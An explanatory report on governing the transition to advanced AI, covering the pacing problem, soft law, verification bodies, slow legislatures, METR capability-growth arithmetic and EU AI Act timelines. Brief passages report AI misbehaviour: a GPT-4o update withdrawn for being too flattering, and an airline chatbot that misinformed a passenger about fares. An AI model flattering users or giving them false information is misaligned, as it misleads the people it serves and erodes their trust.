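# Institutions for managing the transition to advanced AI, and why governments respond slowly to technological change

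## The gap between AI and government, and the bodies proposed to fill it

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI that can do much of the work people now do spreads through the economy and society. During this period, governments will have to revise tax systems, labour programmes and safety laws. Such revisions usually take years, while AI companies release markedly stronger systems every few months. Lawyers, economists and some AI companies have therefore proposed that expert committees, licensed inspectors, charities, an industry standards body and other organisations do part of the work in the meantime. Some of these would be wholly private and others partly public. A few already exist, but many are still proposals.

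Such questions fall under the research field of advanced AI governance. Maas (2023), in the literature review *Advanced AI governance*, defines the field as the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that help the world choose what role advanced AI will have and "navigate the transition to that world".

The transition has an economic part and a social part. The economic part concerns jobs, wages, tax revenue and the ownership of the gains, which are all linked. If a firm can use an AI system to do an employee's work, the employee may lose the job or keep it at lower pay. A government that relies on taxing wages then collects less just when more people need support, and the saving goes to whoever owns the firm or the AI system. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei fears an economy stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality. He is an interested party, as chief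 executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Economists disagree about how likely this is. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a call to prepare for it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). One of the organisers, Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a blog post about the statement, cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists from June 2026, in which half expected no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. The survey doesn't necessarily contradict the call, since many people could lose a job and need another even if the total number of jobs stays the same.

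Trade with China is the usual precedent. Glenn Hubbard, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under George W. Bush, and Luke Pardue discuss it in a commentary in Mint. On balance, the trade lowered prices and created service jobs. But it hurt places that depended on manufacturing, governments did little to reconnect workers there to the economy, and the political backlash continues. Hubbard and Pardue suspect that opposition to new data centres is the start of a similar backlash against AI.

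The social part covers safety, security and public trust. Amodei wants outsiders to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated AI research that would speed up the other three. Trust is harder to test for. People have little reason to put up with the disruption if they believe that the gains will go to somebody else or that nobody has checked the systems.

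### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. It is not certain who first used the phrase. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) credits a 2007 work by Moses and a 2011 book from Arizona State University, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. The book's editors, professors Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, had conceived a "Pacing Project" funded by the university's centre for applied ethics. The idea dates back at least to 1922, when the sociologist William Ogburn wrote of a "cultural lag" between inventions and the customs that have to adjust to them.

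One of Gary Marchant's examples in the book is American air pollution law. Congress tied its requirements for cleaning up ozone to the ozone standard then in force and made no allowance for a change in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. When the standard changed, as the drafters knew it would, the law was out of date, and enforcing the requirements as written would have been absurd.

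The American government's lawsuit against Microsoft was slow, but it does not show that competition had already made regulation unnecessary. Adam Thierer, in The Bridge (2018), argues that the browsers Firefox and Chrome made the late-1990s attempt to break up the company moot by becoming serious competitors. But Microsoft settled in 2001, several years before either browser appeared.

Even a legislature that could pass a law in a week would face the Collingridge dilemma, which dates from 1980. Society can still steer a technology while it is young, but does not yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls the two possible mistakes "reckless action" and "paralysis". Amodei says that Anthropic, faced with this choice in 2023 and 2024, chose to ask for disclosure rules because detailed safety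 requirements might have missed the real risks.

Not everyone thinks the gap is bad. Thierer thinks advocates of innovation are broadly right that it has a "pacing benefit", because it gives old rules less chance to hold up useful inventions, though he does not want governments to give up oversight. Amodei, who wants much more regulation than Thierer, accepts that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, because they have serious powers and should not use them hastily.

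### Who writes the rule, and who enforces it

Hard law means statutes, regulations and treaties. Soft law means standards, codes and pledges that set expectations but that no government directly enforces. American Action Forum's *What policymakers need to know about soft law* quotes a similar definition from Marchant and Braden Allenby. Marchant gives an example from stem cell research in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). The top academic journals publish only scientists who can show that they followed the field's agreed standards, so scientists who ignore the standards damage their careers even without police enforcement.

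Most soft law for AI lacks the kind of backing that the journals provide. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 AI soft law programmes from around the world and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. They were surprised to find that governments had set up more of the programmes than any other kind of organisation had, so soft law is not the same as private rule-making. Soft law can also become binding. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* traces the transparency and accountability requirements in the European Union's AI Act back to ethics guidelines that an expert group drew up in 2019.

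Self-regulation is narrower, with an industry setting and enforcing its own rules, as the American film industry does when its trade association gives films age ratings. In co-regulation, the government sets the aims and private bodies write or apply the detailed rules. British television advertising works this way. Parliament made the communications regulator Ofcom responsible for keeping misleading and harmful advertisements off the air, and Ofcom contracted the daily work to the Advertising Standards Authority, which is funded by a levy on advertising.

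In a hybrid organisation, public authorities and private parties share authority, funding or work. Many American charter schools are hybrids, because the state grants the charter and pays for each pupil while a private non-profit board runs the school. Proposals for AI hybrids can be very loose. ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* describes an industry taskforce that wants a "Prosperity Compact" between government, business, regions and citizens within twelve months, and its backers include executives at Microsoft and Cisco.

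All of these arrangements are open to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to favour the interests of those it oversees. Making the overseer a public body does not prevent this on its own. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but practising dentists held most of its seats, and it ordered salons and shops that sold cheaper teeth whitening to stop. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from antitrust law.

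### Five jobs for a transition institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) contains an early list of functions for international bodies, from distributing the most advanced AI systems to setting safety standards. Most of the functions proposed for managing the transition, including its economic part, fall under five jobs: measuring what is happening, setting standards, verifying claims, coordinating the parties, and paying or insuring people.

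The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a small independent institute for measurement, with about fourteen resident scholars and $12 million a year. The scholars would assess whether companies' safety frameworks constrain what the companies do, and after an accident they would try to establish facts that all sides could accept. They would need no access to proprietary models, which keeps the institute cheap but means they could not find out for themselves what a model can do. The institute would not count lost jobs. Amodei wants governments to do that by expanding their economic statistics, because governments hold kinds of data that companies do not.

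Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a new US-led standards body to vet the most capable general-purpose AI models before release. His company is a frontier developer, meaning it trains such models. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* describes his plan, which is based on Wall Street's self-regulator.

A standard does little if each company checks its own compliance, which is the reason for independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is a private body, approved by a public authority, that assesses whether an AI system meets stated safety or risk criteria. Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to be lenient. A more basic obstacle is that neither the evaluation methods nor a body of certified assessors exists yet, and building them will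 take several years, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute is particularly worried that Congress could quickly displace state AI laws and leave nothing in their place while the methods and assessors are still being developed.

The best-known proposal for coordination is the governance coordinating committee, which Marchant and Wallach (2015), in *Coordinating technology governance*, compare to an orchestra conductor. The committee would watch a technology develop, point out gaps in existing rules that pose serious risks, and work with the companies, agencies and other groups involved to find ways to close them. Others had wanted a coordinator inside government. A presidential bioethics commission, for example, had asked for one for synthetic biology, according to the magazine version of the proposal, *Coordinating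 Technology Governance* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Among proposals for paying or insuring people, wage insurance comes up most readily. It replaces part of the lost income when a laid-off worker takes a new job at lower pay. Amodei favours it, as do Hubbard and Pardue, who note that it was already part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme dating back to 1962, but that strict eligibility rules limited its use. Such a scheme could start through a trigger, a measurable condition fixed in advance that begins a payment or a rule without a new political decision. Outside government, the non-profit Windfall Trust works on how to share the gains from AI.

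These jobs require very different amounts of power. Fourteen scholars can measure a good deal with public documents and a modest endowment. Verification requires a company to give the verifier access. Income support for a large part of the workforce would cost so much that, in practice, only taxes could fund it, and Amodei suggests taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. So an argument that private bodies can do one of these jobs may not hold for another.

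### Two starting positions

Marchant has argued for many years for acting without waiting for legislators. In *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Wallach and Marchant, 2013), he and Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, wrote that regulation by government agencies "will not suffice" by itself. *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018) described a "total mismatch" between what governments were doing and what oversight of AI needed. Marchant's favourite example is nanotechnology. In an article for the Carnegie Council, he recalled people insisting some fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern it, yet in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law can apply across borders in the meantime, and its authors can drop measures that fail.

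Another argument for private bodies is that public ones do not last. The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* cites the US AI Safety Institute, which the government dismantled and repurposed in less than two years. The alternatives look little better, since Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 and industry-funded bodies tend to drift towards consensus. These problems motivate the proposal for an endowment that the donor cannot take back, which would free the scholars from their funder but also leave them answerable to hardly anyone.

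Marchant raises what may be the most serious objection to his own view. Voluntary guidelines work best when companies gain by following them, for instance because their products then work with those of other companies. But a company will sometimes have to give up profit to follow AI guidelines, for example by not deploying ways to manipulate its customers, and it is not obvious why it would agree to that.

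Some proposals start from government because only a government can forbid a release or raise a tax, and in a democracy voters can remove it if it does so badly. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *White House working group on AI* that no single company should have the discretion to release systems that endanger national security or the economy, and that the government must be able to test the most powerful models itself, as it oversees aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Orynbayev (2026), in *We need a Department of AI*, draws on his part in steering Kazakhstan out of the 2008 financial crisis to argue that a White House "AI czar" is not enough. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international agency because they do not want to leave governing AI to a handful of companies or a few powerful states.

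On this view, governments should be made faster. *Radical Optionality* proposes reporting duties for AI companies, powers to gather information, and protection for whistleblowers, which would build capacity before anyone knows which rules will be necessary. Marchant's remedies in the 2011 book also included faster rule-making, along with laws that expire unless legislators renew them. The dispute is more about whether such reforms can arrive in time. Timing is also a problem for private bodies if certified assessors are several years away.

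The two positions also depend on each other more than their advocates tend to admit. Marchant observes that soft law for self-driving cars has a chance of working because manufacturers want to avoid formal regulation, which would cost them more. That motive would disappear if no company believed a government might act. In his introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland similarly says that people often settle disputes privately after considering what a court would otherwise do.

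Some recent plans divide the work accordingly. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block a dangerous model, with testing done either by an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists frontier developers' existing voluntary commitments and testing partnerships and calls for the federal government to build on them. Amodei's company, Anthropic, and OpenAI would both be subject to the rules they are helping to design, which is a reason to read the details closely. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, trusts neither AI companies nor national governments with the decision and would give it to an independent citizens' assembly. The assembly would have a better claim than a company to speak for the public, but it would still need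 someone with the power to carry out its decisions.

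## Why governments respond slowly, and when they do not

A government usually needs two steps to turn a concern into an enforceable rule, and either can take years. The legislature passes a statute, and an agency then writes the detailed requirements, which companies can challenge in court.

### Passing the law and writing the rules

In the United States, a bill normally has to pass a committee and the full chamber in both the House and the Senate, in identical wording, and then be signed by the president. In the Senate, a minority can usually prevent a vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. Political scientists call such hurdles veto points. If a bill faced six of them and had an 80 per cent chance at each, it would clear all six only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). This calculation assumes the hurdles are independent, but a bill that party leaders badly want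 tends to clear several together. Even so, opponents need to block a bill at only one hurdle to stop it, and a bill still pending when a two-year Congress ends has to start again.

Technology bills also rank low among Congress's priorities, according to Thierer (2022) in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*. Thierer argues that by the time legislators begin to understand one technology, a more urgent problem has displaced it.

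Governments that face fewer veto points don't always act faster. A British government with a solid majority can pass most of the bills it wants. Yet according to *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025), the government preferred to let existing regulators adapt, and ministers were free to ignore a House of Lords bill that proposed a new AI authority.

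Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* describes notice and comment, the procedure American agencies usually follow to write rules after a statute passes. Officials spend months or years on a draft, publish it, collect comments from the public, revise the text and issue the final rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average. A quicker procedure lets a rule take effect unless somebody objects within a set number of days. It suits minor corrections, but somebody would almost certainly object to a rule on advanced AI.

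Once an agency issues a rule, companies can sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a judge can strike down a rule if the agency ignored important evidence or gave poor reasons, so agencies assemble a long record before they issue anything. Applying an old law to a new technology has also been riskier for agencies since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Some technologies fall under several agencies. A self-driving car, for example, combines robotics, machine learning and road transport, and Margan notes that working out who is responsible for such hybrids also takes time.

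Once officials have put so much effort into a rule, they rarely reopen it. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 per cent only once. This suggests that agencies do not routinely revise their rules, although some of the unrevised rules may still work well. The lack of revision matters more for AI than for products that change little.

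### Staff, information and lobbying

An agency without its own engineers has to wait for outside advice before it can judge a technical claim. Ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Congress has a similar shortage. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions. A dedicated science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office now does some of the same work, but it was set up only in 2019. Thierer accepts that low pay and thin staffing push decisions from Congress to the agencies, but he gives equal weight to a political motive. Legislators can pass a hard choice to regulators and blame them if it goes badly, and better salaries would not remove that temptation.

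Regulators also depend on companies for information. An agency will struggle to defend a rule in court without documents showing the danger, and the company often holds those documents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had unusually good access when four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

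METR was there by invitation, and *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) points out that company policy still decides what access such organisations get, including the "employee-like" access that Anthropic has promised to six METR staff. A regulator with a legal right to the documents would be better placed, but it would still need people who could interpret them. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what much of the evidence meant.

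Lobbying adds to the delay because a company that dislikes a proposed rule benefits from every month it is postponed, even if it eventually passes. With so many veto points, a lobbyist may need to persuade only one committee chair. Margan describes a bolder strategy, sometimes called "Travis's law" after Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive of Uber. The company enters a market where the law is unclear or hostile, grows as fast as it can, and then turns its customers into a lobby against any ban. AI chatbots became popular before most legislatures had debated them, so their makers may already have this protection without having planned it.

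Direct political spending on AI is also large. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund backed by more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. It is hard to tell how much delay such spending causes, because it may also deter legislators from introducing bills in the first place.

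### Elections and rival states

Politicians have weak reasons to prevent a harm that voters cannot yet see. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this with American data on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not on preparation, even though, by the paper's estimate, a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

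American drug law followed this pattern. A bill to strengthen it reached Congress in 1933 and stalled for years. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and by June 1938 the law required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Currie and colleagues think AI regulation is similarly reactive, and they fear that a long delay will end in public anger and excessively strict laws. They cite the European Union's AI Act as a law that followed the release of generative AI. The act is a better example of governments moving first, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

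Competition between states gives them another reason to wait. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) analyses this competition as a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose China and the United States would both be better off if both slowed AI development than if neither did. Each still gains by pressing ahead, because it takes the lead if the other slows down and avoids falling behind if the other does not. So both press ahead and end up worse off than if both had slowed down.

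Dasdan's evidence includes the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons governance. The paper is preliminary work by one author with AI assistance, and armies at war are a poor guide to how governments would behave when considering safety tests. The paper's model also allows only restraint or no restraint, while many AI rules fall in between and would hardly slow a developer down.

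Rivalry can even speed up legislation. Thierer's example of a technology bill that did pass is the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, which tightened restrictions on foreign telecoms suppliers such as Huawei. The Senate approved it without a dissenting vote.

### Collingridge's dilemma and software updates

The Collingridge dilemma would remain even if all these obstacles disappeared. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge illustrated it with an early twentieth-century British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. The commissioners could see the dust, but nobody could have predicted what cars would do to cities and the air with enough confidence to justify restricting them. By the time those effects were clear, towns, jobs and fuel supplies had developed around the car, so changing the car meant changing them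 too, which made late control expensive. Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies whose errors show up quickly and cost little to correct, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

AI software seems at first to be that kind of technology. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user within a day. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering. Regulators can sometimes force a correction too. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which Currie and colleagues mention, came at the end of March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check.

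Dependence on the software can be much harder to reverse. When OpenAI replaced the fifteen-month-old GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. A business that has replaced staff with a model would lose far more if a regulator withdrew it. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then keep a copy, and no update or recall will reach every copy.

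Continual updating also makes AI's effects harder to foresee. Regulators have often waited for a technology to mature before regulating it, reasonably, because many inventions fail. Margan doubts that this works for AI, which keeps changing while officials draft the rule. Officials may learn little about June's model from a safety test of January's. Collingridge's dilemma therefore holds for AI, though it applies less strictly to faults that a company can fix on its own servers than to habits and jobs that have come to depend on the model.

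For such cases, Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 2* recommends rules with an expiry date, or sunset clause, so that regulators can observe the effects before they commit themselves. Marchant made the same recommendation in 2011.

### How far AI moves during a two-year delay

If AI capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *L* months from proposal to enforcement, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in that time. For a rule that takes two years, the factor is about 11 if capability doubles every seven months, and 64 if it doubles every four.

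Estimates of *d* usually come from METR's time horizon. METR times how long people take to do each task in a set, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The online post *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate, that the time horizon doubled every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, using a revised set of tasks and new testing software, compared with 165 days on the old set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), from November, gives four months.

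| Time to make the rule | Doubling every 7 months | Every 165 days | Every 131 days | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 21-fold | 48-fold | 64-fold |

The answer is very sensitive to *d*. Reducing *d* from 165 to 131 days more than doubles the two-year figure, although that revision came from changes to METR's tests, not to the models.

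The formula also implies that if officials can tolerate tenfold growth between the proposal and its enforcement, *L* must be no more than *d* × log₂10, or about 3.3*d*. That is 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, but only 13 if it is four.

The pace may have risen again. In a study at Anthropic, METR estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. The study used a different index from the time horizon, so it would be wrong simply to halve *d*.

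Measurements of new models can also be delayed. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity can hold up its results for a model or lead it to skip the model altogether. In the METR post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

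METR's chart covers only tasks from programming and AI research. It does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out. A 64-fold increase in task length does not make AI 64 times as dangerous or as useful to the economy. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, complaining that people read too much into the chart.

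Even as a measure of difficulty, the scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

AI seems to perform worse on real work than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure is approximate because it includes Naam's own correction for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

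But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports fast progress on the same kind of work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent. Models seem to be worse at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

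How much the growth matters also depends on the rule. A limit on the computing power that a developer may use in training can become obsolete, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less, while a duty to report serious accidents means the same thing after six doublings. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, therefore want an expert panel to revise such computing limits regularly. They note that the EU's AI Act already lets the Commission update its computing threshold without a full vote in Parliament. Such a clause speeds up revisions, but the original law still has to pass in the ordinary way.

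### Operation Warp Speed and the 2008 bank rescues

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme for developing and buying Covid-19 vaccines, on 15 May 2020. The programme's budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion by October. On 22 July, the government agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if their vaccine was authorised. The Food and Drug Administration authorised it on 11 December, less than seven months after the programme began. The vaccine still went through its main safety trial, which had about 44,000 participants. Much of the time saved came from manufacturing doses before the trial results were known, at the risk of having to throw them away.

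The bank rescues of 2008 were faster still. On 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. On 20 September, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and the Dow Jones share index fell by about 7 per cent that day. A revised bill passed on 3 October, and President Bush signed it within hours. On 14 October, the Treasury set aside $250 billion of the money to buy shares in banks. The British government announced its own rescue on 8 October and committed £37 billion to three banks within five days.

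In both crises, the harm was visible and growing by the day, so legislators cleared every veto point at once. Much of the legal authority already existed. A 1932 law let the Federal Reserve lend in an emergency, and laws from 2004 and 2005 allowed the emergency authorisation of medicines and shielded their makers from most lawsuits. Officials also had wide discretion. Congress had expected the Treasury to buy troubled mortgage assets, but the law was worded loosely enough that the Treasury could buy bank shares when that seemed more likely to work.

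Both programmes also offered companies money, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate. A rule forbidding an AI company from releasing a product would meet much more resistance. Restrictions can also be quick, as Italy's order against ChatGPT was, but the Italian regulator used privacy powers it already had.

The payments went to a small number of large organisations, and the same governments were much slower when they had to reach individuals. Warp Speed's leaders hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then, because state and local health departments had to organise the injections. In February 2009, the Obama administration announced mortgage relief for three to four million homeowners, but by the end of the year only about 66,000 had a permanent reduction in their payments. Mortgage companies had to check each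 borrower's income and paperwork. Unemployment offices had similar trouble in 2020. So the speed of the bank rescues is weak evidence that a government could quickly support millions of workers who lost their jobs to AI.

### Due process, political choice and existing law

Some delay protects people. Comment periods let people point out mistakes in rules that will affect them, and courts stop agencies from exceeding their powers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took about six weeks to pass the Patriot Act, which greatly widened the government's surveillance powers. As a safeguard, Congress set expiry dates for sixteen of the act's provisions, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. This is a problem for Margan's proposal, since a sunset clause protects people only if legislators are willing to let the rule lapse.

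Much of the delay, however, protects nobody. Leaving an engineering post vacant or making a bill wait two years for a hearing does nothing for due process. American agencies can already issue a rule before taking comments if they show good cause, which courts can review. Reformers could widen that exception for AI without abolishing comment or review, although agencies would be tempted to claim emergencies too often.

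Another objection is that the phrase "pacing problem" makes a political choice sound inevitable. Some governments are slow because companies have persuaded them to be, or because ministers prefer to wait. The bank rescues support this view, since the same Congress acted within weeks when it thought it had to. But even a government determined to regulate AI would need to hire experts, gather evidence and survive lawsuits. To the extent that the objection is right, it also weakens the case for private bodies, because companies that can slow down a legislature can probably also slow down a committee with no legal powers.

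Finally, new laws may be less urgent than they seem because old ones already apply. In 1996, the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued that the internet did not need its own branch of law, any more than horses did, because general rules on contracts, property and injury would cover it. Thierer similarly argues that new technologies are already subject to product liability, recalls and rules against deceptive practices. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal applied existing law to AI when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him.

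Currie and colleagues reply that AI is too opaque and its risks too widespread for general principles to suffice. A court can usually compensate people only after an injury, and only if they can show who caused it. No company could pay for the damage from a true catastrophe. General law can also be slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its dominance in internet search in October 2020 and won a ruling on remedies only in September 2025. By then, the judge had to consider competition from AI chatbots that had not existed when the case began.

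The argument from existing law is weakest for the economic side of the transition. Someone who loses a job to a cheaper AI system can rarely sue, because replacing a worker with software is normally legal.

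## The EU AI Act and the UK AI Security Institute compared

In response to advanced AI, the European Union wrote a comprehensive law, the AI Act, and then hired people to enforce it, while the United Kingdom hired people to test AI models and put off writing a law. Both deal with the same small group of mostly American companies, so we can compare how quickly each started and what each can make a company do.

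### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, put detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, and left most of the rest alone. General-purpose models, which can write both essays and computer programs, did not fit this scheme because they have no fixed use. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the draft did not define them.

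ChatGPT, which appeared on 30 November 2022, was only part of the reason legislators added these models. National governments had been discussing general-purpose systems since late 2021, and covered them in the joint position they adopted six days after ChatGPT's release, but left the details for later. ChatGPT's popularity made the subject urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament wrote firm duties for the models' makers into its own position. That November, France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation instead. France and Germany each had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The dispute ran into the last weeks of the negotiations, which ended in December 2023 with binding duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

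The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes made in 2026.

| Step | Date | Months since previous step | Main reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the act | 21 April 2021 | – | – |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 | Negotiations, then final votes, legal editing and translation |
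| Bans on prohibited uses apply | 2 February 2025 | 6 | Notice period in the act |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 6 | Notice period, partly for writing a code of practice |
| Commission can investigate and fine model makers | 2 August 2026 | 12 | Grace year in the act |
| Duties for high-risk uses apply | 2 December 2027 | 16 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | 2 August 2028 | 8 | Postponed from August 2027 |

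The European Commission gained the power to fine makers of AI models 63 months after the AI Act was proposed. If AI capability doubled every seven months, which was METR's older estimate, it doubled nine times in that period. Politics and procedure took up 39 of those months, and legislators added the other 24 to give companies and regulators time to prepare. During the last 12 months, makers of the most advanced models had to assess the models' risks and notify the Commission of new models under development, but the Commission could not yet punish them. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys.

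The high-risk rules are late for different reasons. The act leaves much of their technical detail to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Those bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. Several national governments were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) finds both reasons in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that postponed the rules. The delay in the standards is some evidence against the assumption that private bodies work faster than legislatures.

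The Commission's original version tied the length of the postponement to when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for most high-risk uses, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* This trigger would have been risky because companies help write the standards and could have delayed their own duties by working slowly. The final law sets fixed dates instead.

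The EU passed the Omnibus quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the proposal to 19 November 2025, and the law took effect on 27 July 2026, just over eight months later. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this the very last minute, because the old deadline was 2 August. The fixed deadline evidently helped, although agreeing to postpone a duty is easier than agreeing to impose one.

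The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December, the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps. It sent the questions under the Digital Services Act, which it had been enforcing for years.

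### The Code of Practice as co-regulation

The act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or people losing control of an AI system. The act gives little detail on how to do this, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

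The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. The Commission had set up the office by its own decision in January 2024 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025), without waiting for the act to pass. The office appointed 13 independent experts, most of them researchers, as chairs and vice-chairs. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups took part. The work began on 30 September 2024, went through three public drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the act's deadline and just over three weeks before companies' duties began.

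Still, nine months is fast compared with the harmonised standards. One likely reason is that the chairs could settle a disagreement themselves, while standards committees generally look for consensus.

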